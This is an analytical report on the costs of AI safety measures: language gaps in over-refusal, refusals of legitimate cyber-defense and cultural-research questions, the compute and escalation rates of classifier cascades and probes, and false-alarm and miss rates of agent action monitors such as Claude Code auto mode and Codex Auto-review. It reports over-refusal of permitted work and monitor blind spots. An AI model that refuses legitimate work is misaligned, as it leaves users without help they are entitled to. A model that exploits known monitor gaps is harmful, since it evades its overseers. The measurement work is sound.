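Refusal rates also vary widely among sets of borderline prompts. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, ran 100 English prompts from each of the three sets through Google's Gemma-3-27B. The model refused 1% of the OR-Bench prompts, 15% of the XSTest prompts and 22% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. A developer who multiplies the share of borderline traffic by one of these rates needs to know which set the traffic resembles.

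### Six languages, four models

Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether refusal training disadvantages speakers of some languages more than others. Comparing answers across languages can't show this, because models are weaker in some languages for other reasons. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, an average of 10% of English answers and 60% of Zulu answers scored poorly across ten models. Most of that gap is probably due to the models being weaker in Zulu.

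They therefore compared each model with a copy that no longer refuses, which they call the unaligned model. They made the copy by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and editing the weights so that the model can't produce it. They took 100 English prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for a total of 1,800 prompts in six languages. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two answers to each prompt was more useful, then judged again with their order reversed. The "safety cost" is how often the judge preferred the unaligned model's answer, so 50% is a tie.

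| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost in English** | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese, points above or below English | −6.0 | +5.6 | +16.1 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +1.8 | +11.6 | +20.1 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +4.6 | +12.9 | +19.3 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +3.8 | +12.2 | +20.1 | −13.6 |
| Thai | −1.2 | +12.5 | +21.1 | −12.4 |
| **Mean of the five** | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

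Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently bear a higher cost. Their figures support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama-3.3 shows hardly any difference on average, and on Qwen3 the cost is lower in every other language than in English. The cost is higher than in English in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and language. The average over the four models is about 5 points above English, but this doesn't represent the result for any of them.

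The differences between languages are more informative than the percentages themselves. Gemma-3's 17.5% in English means the judge usually preferred the model with its refusals intact, even on prompts chosen to trigger them. This is probably because the editing also somewhat damaged the model's general abilities. On a multilingual test of those abilities, Gemma-3 scored 66.0 and its edited copy 62.2.

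All of these prompts are borderline, so the study faces the same objection as XSTest and OR-Bench. Yoon and colleagues tested this with 300 ordinary instructions. The average gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2 on Gemma-3, and from 10.9 to −0.1 on Qwen2.5. For a general assistant with 1% borderline traffic, the expected gap would be about 6.3 points on Gemma-3 and zero on Qwen2.5. The 19.3-point figure is therefore about three times too high for such an assistant on Gemma-3, though the remaining gap isn't trivial. On Qwen2.5, however, the gap for Chinese was slightly larger on ordinary prompts (7.1 points) than on borderline ones (5.6).

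Outright refusals of ordinary questions are rare in most languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of *HealMed*'s open-ended medical questions overall, but 2% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and at most 0.25% in each of the other seven languages. Three newer models refused at most 0.25% in any language. With 400 answers per language, GPT-4o's 2% amounts to eight refusals, so the exact ratio between languages is uncertain, but Zulu and Swahili account for nearly all of its refusals.

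A language can be too broad a category, as "biology" was for Fable 5's filters. Many people write Arabic in Latin letters, especially in chat messages. Zbib and colleagues tested five small models on harmless prompts in this form, and refusal rates ranged from 3.3% for Fanar, a model made for Arabic, to 49.6% for Llama 3. On their main test, mostly in standard written Arabic, Fanar had the highest refusal rate of the five on harmless prompts (28.8%), while Llama 3 refused only 10.6%. The two tests used different prompts, and the romanised ones were synthetic, but a developer who chose a model by the standard Arabic results could badly misjudge how it would behave in a chat app.

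The triggers for mistaken refusals can also differ by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests to rewrite hate speech without the hate. Swear words seemed to cause many of the mistaken refusals in Spanish but few in German, Korean or Chinese, so a fix aimed at swearing would mostly help Spanish speakers.

### When a low cost means weak protection

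Yoon and colleagues also measured how much safety refusal training added in each language. They gave harmful prompts to each model and its unaligned copy, and counted the drop in unsafe answers as the safety gain. They report that most non-English languages suffer a "double penalty", with a smaller safety gain and a higher cost than English.

By their own figures, the double penalty appears in 9 of the 20 combinations, and none of the nine has a large shortfall on both counts. On Gemma-3, refusal training cut unsafe answers by 78 percentage points in English and by 76 to 77 in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, but the performance loss was much larger in those four languages. On Llama-3.3, the safety gain was 4 to 6 points smaller in Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, but the extra performance loss was under 5 points. The evidence for unequal performance losses with similar protection is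 therefore stronger than the evidence for the double penalty.

Yoon and colleagues think Qwen3 refuses few harmless requests outside English because it rarely refuses any requests in other languages, including harmful ones. Results from the released model clearly support this only in Korean, where 10.2% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 6.7% in English and 3.5% in Chinese.

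The researchers have better evidence from an experiment in which they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model. Both copies got the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One then got 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other got 20,000 safety examples in English. The cost of the safety examples was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the four other languages tested. Refusals learned in English carried over only partly to other languages, as the similarity account predicts.

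The effect can be extreme in less common languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gives refusal rates for four open models on 100 prompts in each language. Llama-3.1-8B refused 100% of the prompts in English and 7% in Somali, while Gemma-2-9B refused 100% and 60%. If the prompts are harmful, as the English rates suggest, Somali speakers have much less protection than English speakers, but they would appear to be getting better service on a dashboard that showed only refusals.

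### Answers that lose quality without a refusal

Refusal counts don't include answers that leave things out. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals explain most of the differences between languages. Gemma-3 refused 22% of those prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese, a gap of 31 points, and the cost differed by 30 points. On the broader OR-Bench set, it refused 1% in English and 6% in Korean, but the cost rose from 7.5% to 33%. A 5-point increase in refusals can't account for a 25.5-point increase in cost, so most of it must come from answers that the judge found less useful.

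One of the study's examples is a request for steps to test security cameras. Qwen2.5 gave ten sensible steps. Its unaligned copy gave fourteen, including tests of camera movement and connected alarms, and the judge rated that answer slightly better. A user who saw only Qwen2.5's answer would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

For pairs in which both models answered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons. The most common were that the better answer was more practical or more comprehensive. Because these labels cover wins by either model, they don't prove that refusal training makes answers thinner. Answer length also contributes to the gaps between languages, which shrank by about 30% on Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 when the researchers kept only pairs of similar length. The judge seems reliable, since it agreed with a native speaker in 88–93% of cases where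 both picked a winner.

Weidener and colleagues found partial answers in biology, too. They sent 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, which differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, although the refusals by Anthropic's models seem to come from filters on its API rather than from training. Across all models, 30% of responses were refusals and another 16% were partial answers that left out something substantial. Partial answers were more common for harmless human proteins (18%) than for the most dangerous targets (13.5%), where models more often refused outright. A laboratory that compared models by refusal rate alone would miss these partial answers, which would be most common in its least dangerous work.

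### Students defending a network

The best evidence on a single profession comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models during the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Since these are real requests in their natural proportions, not prompts written as a test, the figure needs no correction for how common borderline prompts are, provided that a security team's work resembles the competition.

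The rates for individual tasks differ enormously:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

A team that split its requests equally between hardening and malware analysis would expect 39% of them to be refused, while a team that only read logs would expect almost none.

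The pattern fits the account of refusal triggers. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of other requests. But vocabulary alone predicted refusals poorly. Campbell and colleagues trained one classifier on word lists and another on embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning. Given one refused and one answered request, the embedding classifier would identify the refused one 83% of the time and the word-list classifier 57% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models seem to react to how closely a request resembles an attack overall, and a defender's questions necessarily resemble an attacker's.

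The models refused students more often when they explained that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or a defensive role, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these explanations and left the task unchanged, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. This is awkward for developers of security agents, who would naturally describe the agent's role and authority in its instructions.

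The true rates are probably lower than these. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. In a check of 200 responses, the software counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. The error may be largest for the tasks with the highest rates. The three models also date from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current model would refuse.

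### Questions about values

Refusal training also affects people who study or discuss social attitudes. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as gay rights, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign, such as how important family is. Models that had completed their training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. Across all 26 models, including early versions that barely refuse anything, the gap narrows from 11.5 percentage points to 7.3.

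Models often seem to have the information needed to answer questions they refuse. Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer at the moment it refused, and compared them with poll results from the relevant country. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these withheld answers scored 0.718, and the answers models gave to sensitive questions scored 0.690. The difference is small, but it suggests that the withheld answers are at least as accurate as the ones given. In one model, OLMo-32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over successive stages of training, while the accuracy of the answers it did give hardly changed after the first stage.

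The drawbacks of refusal training again depend on the model and the country. ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, had a gap of 37.6 points between sensitive and benign questions, while GPT-5 had almost none. Questions about Palestine drew the most refusals (35%), although the models' answers about Palestine were the most accurate.

These results are rough because they rest on only 29 sensitive questions. Averaged over all 864 questions, the extra 11.5 points of refusals would come to 0.4 points, but a researcher who studies attitudes to gay rights or domestic violence would face the full 11.5.

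## Constitutional Classifiers: computing cost and the share of traffic escalated

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To train them, the company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and has a language model generate example conversations about each. The first version increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reports that its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, increases computing by about 1% and has a refusal rate of 0.05%. Fable 5's later filters were deliberately much broader, so these rates don't apply to them.

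### The first system

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it midway. Both were versions of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both ran on every exchange.

To estimate the extra computing, the researchers took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and averaged their lengths, which came to 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. They then applied Anthropic's own prices. At the time, Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million input tokens. For N tokens of input and M of output, the overhead is therefore about

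0.8 (N + M) ÷ (3N + 15M).

The average input and output lengths give an overhead of 23.8%, almost exactly the published figure. But the overhead would be 6% for a writing tool that takes in 500 tokens and produces 2,000, and 26% for a contract reviewer that takes in 50,000 and produces 300. The published average is close to the top of the possible range because the typical Claude.ai exchange had about 32 times as much input as output.

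The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that it was not statistically significant. The increase was much clearer in chemistry. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from WildChat, a public set of conversations with ChatGPT, and the classifiers blocked 3.4% of them beyond those the model itself refused. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA.

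The 0.38 figure also depends on what the constitution forbids. This version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same methods to the broader constitution from an earlier prototype, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The prototype itself, tuned for security above all, refused about 44% of traffic, an average high enough to rule out a system for almost any product.

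### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing its classifiers need. Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges each answer together with the question. This was more secure but took 50% more computing. Anthropic then added a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to the larger one. Only the larger one can refuse. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and the share of traffic passed on is the escalation rate.

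If the first classifier wrongly flags harmless traffic, the result is extra computing rather than a refusal, so its threshold can be low. The researchers set it to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their test data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. While a language model processes text, it computes thousands of internal values, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies these by weights learned in training and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

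The final system screened a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic without its decisions taking effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges. Some of the refused exchanges may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so the share of traffic wrongly refused could be lower.

| System | Computing (first system = 100) | Refused in production | False positive setting on WildChat | Model guarded |
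|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.1% | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.1% for the second stage alone | Claude Opus 4 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | none given | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, whose 2025 figure was 0.38 percentage points. The first row of the table is Anthropic's later version of the same two-classifier design, and the drop from its 0.073% is only about a third. The refusal rate was already below 0.05%, at 0.036%, before the probe was added. In everyday use, the probe mainly reduced the computation needed for the checks.

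Anthropic gives the 1% overhead for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, whereas the 0.05% comes from Sonnet 4.5's. The overhead is a percentage of the compute the guarded model itself uses, so if the same checks protected a model that used a fifth as much, the 1% would become 5%.

### The cost of a cascade

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on an average exchange, c₂ the cost of running the second, and e the escalation rate. Every exchange goes through the first stage and a fraction e also goes through the second, so the average cost is c₁ + e·c₂. Dividing by c₂ gives the cost relative to running the second classifier on everything:

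relative cost = c₁/c₂ + e.

In Anthropic's two-classifier cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. If a probe that uses almost no compute replaces the first stage, c₁/c₂ is close to zero and the relative compute is about e, the share of traffic escalated, or 0.055. The ratio of 0.43 to 0.055 is 7.9, which agrees with the eightfold reduction in the paper.

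The formula fits another of their results less well. They attribute a threefold reduction in computing cost to the newer second-stage classifier alone and a 5.4-fold reduction to the whole cascade, which implies a relative cost of 3 ÷ 5.4 = 0.56 instead of 0.43. All these inputs are rounded, and the formula leaves out a real system's overheads, so it is better for comparing traffic mixes than for setting a budget.

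| Escalation rate | First stage costs a third of the second | Nearly free probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.39 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 1.00 |

As a first stage, the probe uses less compute than the classifier in every row, but the probe system's total varies far more with the traffic. If the escalation rate rises from 5.5% to 55%, the two-classifier cascade uses 2.3 times as much compute and the probe system ten times as much. The cascade uses a large fixed amount of compute at any escalation rate, while nearly all of the probe system's compute goes to exchanges that look suspicious. At an escalation rate above two thirds, the two-classifier cascade would use more compute than sending everything straight to the second stage.

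An escalation rate of 55% is plausible for some products. The overall rate is an average over subjects, e = Σ wₖeₖ, like the averages in earlier sections. Suppose that 5% of the provider's traffic is about science, and that the probe escalates 53% of it and 3% of everything else. The overall rate is then 5.5%. A laboratory that asks only about science would need nearly ten times as much checking per exchange as the average customer. If escalating 5.5% of exchanges adds about 1% to computing, the laboratory's overhead would be nearly 10%. Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the 5.5% by subject, so this split is only an illustration, but the evidence in the next section makes a similar one likely.

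Length matters too, because a classifier's cost grows with the amount of text. If escalated exchanges are twice as long as average, the second stage costs twice what the formula predicts, so e should be the share of tokens escalated, not the share of requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Google DeepMind that may illustrate this. It combines a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's system, it relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very high or very low, and runs Flash only in between. The paper reports good results from running Flash on 8% of prompts, which should cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. Yet it also reports beating Flash's accuracy at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The two figures may simply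 describe different settings, but some of the test prompts ran to more than 900,000 tokens, so a count of prompts could easily mislead about the cost.

### The same threshold on different traffic

A classifier produces a score for each exchange, and its developer chooses the threshold above which the classifier flags the exchange. Developers usually run the classifier on harmless conversations and pick the threshold that flags an acceptable share of them. Anthropic often used WildChat conversations and a share of 0.1%.

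The first two systems in the table above both had this 0.1% setting. In production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%, so the public data overstated both rates, and by different amounts. Because the classifiers guarded different models, and therefore screened different customers' queries, this difference doesn't prove that they differ in what they flag. The cascade's 0.036% is even harder to compare, because only its second stage had the 0.1% setting, and the first stage can only reduce the number of exchanges that reach it.

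Cunningham and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by setting a probe and two separate classifiers to each flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe caught attacks about as well as the larger classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests, though they don't say how many more.

Classifiers with equal averages can differ in this way because the setting fixes only one number. If vₖ is the share of WildChat in stratum k and fₖ is the classifier's false positive rate there, calibration ensures that

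Σ vₖfₖ = 0.1%,

and many combinations of rates satisfy this. Suppose 2% of the conversations are about science. One classifier flags 0.1% of every subject. Another flags 3% of the science and 0.04% of the rest, which also averages 0.1%. For a company whose requests are 90% science, the first would flag 0.1% and the second 2.7%. The company would want to know which of the two it was getting, and the calibration result is the same for both.

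In Anthropic's final system, the probe's errors can also affect refusals. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two stages into one score, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. If the probe scores harmless virology questions too high, the second classifier has to score them lower to prevent a refusal. Scientists may therefore get more wrong refusals as well as more escalations.

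Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) give fuller figures for cybersecurity in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI language model, and chose a threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless agent sessions in their validation data. They kept that threshold fixed for all other data.

| Harmless traffic | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions | 0.56% |
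| Synthetic agent sessions | 2.5% |
| Single requests about cybersecurity | 5.7% |
| Sessions from deployed use | 6.9% |
| Security conversations from the data vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Agent sessions from the security firm Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The last figure has a standard error of nearly 9 points, but even without it the rates differ by a factor of 17. The probe flagged 5.4% of the full test set, very close to the target, so the calibration worked as intended. But it poorly predicted the rate for any one kind of traffic. Another type of probe with the same validation setting flagged 1.62% of the coding sessions, nearly three times as many as the first.

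Which monitor is better can also depend on the product. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working alone, flagged 0.3% of the coding prompts and 14.1% of the cybersecurity questions. If a product receives only these two kinds of request, Flash raises fewer false alarms than the probe only if cybersecurity questions make up less than about 5% of requests.

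Google chose its thresholds for a general product. The researchers considered occasional false alarms on harmless security questions acceptable, and they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily. That is reasonable for a company whose users mostly ask about other things. A firm that sells security software would probably reverse the weights, but it can't when the provider runs the filter.

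### Who bears each cost

The average escalation rate is the right figure for the provider's computing budget. Anthropic has to buy enough computing to check all of its traffic, and it can use the 5.5% average to estimate the second-stage work, whichever customers that work comes from. It charges every API customer the same list price for a given model, so the developer of a poetry app helps pay for checking a virology lab's requests, and the lab's own bill hardly reflects its escalation rate.

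A company that runs an open model on its own servers with its own cascade loses this pooling and pays for every escalation itself. A security firm that budgets from a general provider's 5.5% could need many times the capacity it expected.

A provider that loosens its first-stage threshold to catch more attacks can spread the cost of the extra computing over all its customers. But any extra wrong refusals will fall mainly on customers whose work looks suspicious.

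The added delay also falls on the affected product. If the second classifier holds up an answer for 300 milliseconds, users wait the full 300 milliseconds for each escalated answer and no longer than before for the others. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the average delay is under 17 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, but no user experiences that average. At an escalation rate of 55%, more than half of all answers would arrive 300 milliseconds late.

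Even a probe can cause some delay, depending on the hardware. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that the time to the first token rises by about 1–2% when its probe also checks the user's input. Alfano and colleagues measured a larger effect on a server with 64 simultaneous users. When their probe shared a graphics processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, although total output fell by only 4.8%. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but the server then needed five processors instead of four. An operator running large jobs overnight would care mostly about the output and the hardware bill, while a voice assistant's developer would care more about the extra tenth of a second.

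## Monitoring long agent runs: false alarms per run

Developers usually publish a monitor's false positive rate per step, meaning per action or model call. Even when this rate is low, false alarms can interrupt many runs.

### From steps to runs

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with probability p, and a flag on one step makes a flag on another neither more nor less likely. A run of n steps then has no false alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

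1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False positive rate per step | 1 step | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 18% | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 99% |

If every false alarm halts the run, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step rarely interrupts tasks that take a few steps, but it stops about two in five runs of 500 steps.

Real runs vary greatly in length. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. The average session had about 13 user prompts and 111 tool calls, which are actions such as editing a file or running a command. The median stretch of unsupervised work lasted about 45 seconds in an Anthropic study of Claude Code, according to The Decoder, while the longest one in a thousand in *SWE-chat* lasted almost an hour or more.

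The average run length is therefore a poor guide to how many runs will have a false alarm. If nine runs in ten have 10 steps and the tenth has 410, the average is 50 steps. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per step, 4% of the short runs and 81% of the long ones would have at least one false alarm. That is 12% of all runs, compared with the 18% in the table for runs of 50 steps.

### Why false alarms cluster

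The formula also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over runs, but an agent working on something the monitor handles badly will probably trigger it repeatedly.

The average number of false alarms per run is n × p, or 0.5 for 500 steps at 0.1%, however the alarms are spread across runs. If they are independent, 39% of runs have at least one, and most of those have only one. Suppose instead that they all come from one run in twenty, where the monitor wrongly flags 2% of steps. The rate over all runs is still 0.1%, but only 5% of runs are affected, with about ten false alarms each. Assuming independence would then overstate the number of affected runs by a factor of eight and greatly understate the number of false alarms in each.

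A developer can still limit the share of runs with a false alarm without knowing how the alarms cluster, because that share can never exceed the number of steps times the false alarm rate per step (n × p). For runs of 500 steps, a rate of 0.002% per step would keep it to at most 1%, though a threshold that strict would normally let more dangerous actions through. *E-valuator* (2025) instead uses a model to score every step and a statistical test to control the false alarm rate for the whole run.

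Some researchers report the rate per run directly. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that stops unpromising runs early to save compute. On a set of programming tasks, it cut token use by 34% with a false positive rate of 13.64%. If those runs had 50 steps each, a false positive rate of about 0.3% per step, independent across steps, would produce the same rate per run. Another study, cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), found that generic monitoring rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents.

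### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in Claude Code. Previously, Claude Code asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop paying close attention. In auto mode, the classifier decides instead. Recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

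Many actions never reach the classifier, because the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Programmers can review these edits in version control, so they are exempt. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. A fast check gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower check then reasons about whatever the fast one flagged, as in the cascades described earlier.

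| What Anthropic measured | Sample | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, real staff traffic | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false positive rate is based on far more data, but all of it came from Anthropic employees. The classifier has also changed since then, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

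Anthropic acknowledged that even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks if each false alarm ended the session. Instead, the agent receives a denial and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At launch, an automated run with no user to ask ended at that point. Under the newer rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, such a run continues without the blocked action.

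A false alarm in auto mode therefore usually leads to one retry. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of checked actions, three in a row would happen in about one of every 30,000 runs with 500 checked actions. When a run reaches this limit, the cause is almost certainly systematic. Either the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't do, or the classifier wrongly blocks a whole type of harmless action. Anthropic writes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. By default it trusts only the working directory and the code repositories linked to it, so it may repeatedly block harmless uploads to a company's own cloud storage. An administrator can prevent this by listing the repositories, storage and domains that the company trusts.

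Baumann and colleagues found that over 45% of tool calls were shell commands, or about 50 per session. If each has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, sessions are equally long, and false alarms don't cluster, a rough forecast is that 18% of sessions would have at least one. If Anthropic's 10,000 calls included those that skip the classifier, the 0.4% rate would apply to all 111 calls in a session, and the forecast would be 36%.

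The only published figure from a customer is lower. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that a team at the software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so the share of sessions with a false alarm is probably smaller still. Clustering and uneven session lengths would both produce this gap, but Gusto's employees may do different work from the programmers in *SWE-chat*, and they used a later version of the classifier.

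### OpenAI's figures for Codex

OpenAI has a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent called Auto-review judges only the actions that need to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

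The seven denials are 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. If denials are independent, a run of 500 actions has a 30% chance of at least one. Anyone who mistook the 1% for a rate per action would expect a denial in 99% of such runs. Codex stopped to ask in 0.03% of actions, which gives a 14% chance of at least one interruption per run under the same assumption. Some of the denials may have been correct, so the chance of a false alarm could be lower than the chance of a denial.

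Trębacz and colleagues note that the share of actions that need review depends on the work. If an agent had to leave the sandbox for half its actions instead of 7%, and Auto-review denied the same share of those it reviewed, 91% of 500-action runs would include at least one denial. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who see too many routine requests to widen the sandbox for specific safe operations rather than teach the reviewer to approve those requests.

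### When instructions are vague

A monitor that checks for permission has to infer what the user meant to allow. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three products do this on 128 tasks from a benchmark of software operations, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The task instructions often leave out which items the agent may touch. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without mentioning that it may delete only the user's own files.

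Claude Code's classifier blocked 19 of the 52 authorised actions on these tasks (37%), compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's own traffic. It also approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed. With so few actions, none of the three monitors showed a statistically significant ability to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. On banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, the classifier blocked about 12% of authorised actions, so its false positive rate varied about 90-fold across the three kinds of work.

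Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent could change, and reran the monitors on the same actions. Claude Code's false positive rate fell from 42% to 2% and its miss rate from 67% to 8%. (The 42% and 67% differ from the earlier figures because the classifier doesn't always give the same verdict.) The agents also behaved better with clear instructions. When Claude Code repeated the full tasks, the share with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94%.

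Most developers would probably see smaller gains than these, because the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key. Still, clearer instructions can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, whereas changing the threshold normally reduces one and increases the other.

A more capable monitor did not reliably help. Replacing Claude Code's classifier model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 reduced missed forbidden actions from ten to one, but only because Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests to do the slower check, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On AgentDojo, blocked authorised actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

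### Text the user never typed

The filters on Claude Fable 5 and its successors also apply when the models work as agents. Like the filters on Opus 5, they check everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, this includes the model's memory and data from connected services. An agent's risk of a false alarm therefore depends on how much it reads as well as on what its user asks. Suppose an agent reads 300 documents for a market report, and the filter wrongly flags an average of one document in 200. If the flags are independent, 78% of such runs would trigger the filter at least once, even though the user's request was harmless.

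This is another reason to be careful with Anthropic's figure that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger the filter. Heloir Yan (2026), in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a chat user's session is nearly the same as a single request, while an agent's session may contain hundreds. If the 5% came from sessions with two requests each, and all requests carried the same risk, a session with 100 requests would trigger the filter 92% of the time. That estimate is too high for an agent that works through accounts all day, because its hundredth request is as unlikely to concern biology as its first. It may be more accurate for an agent that searches the web on many subjects.

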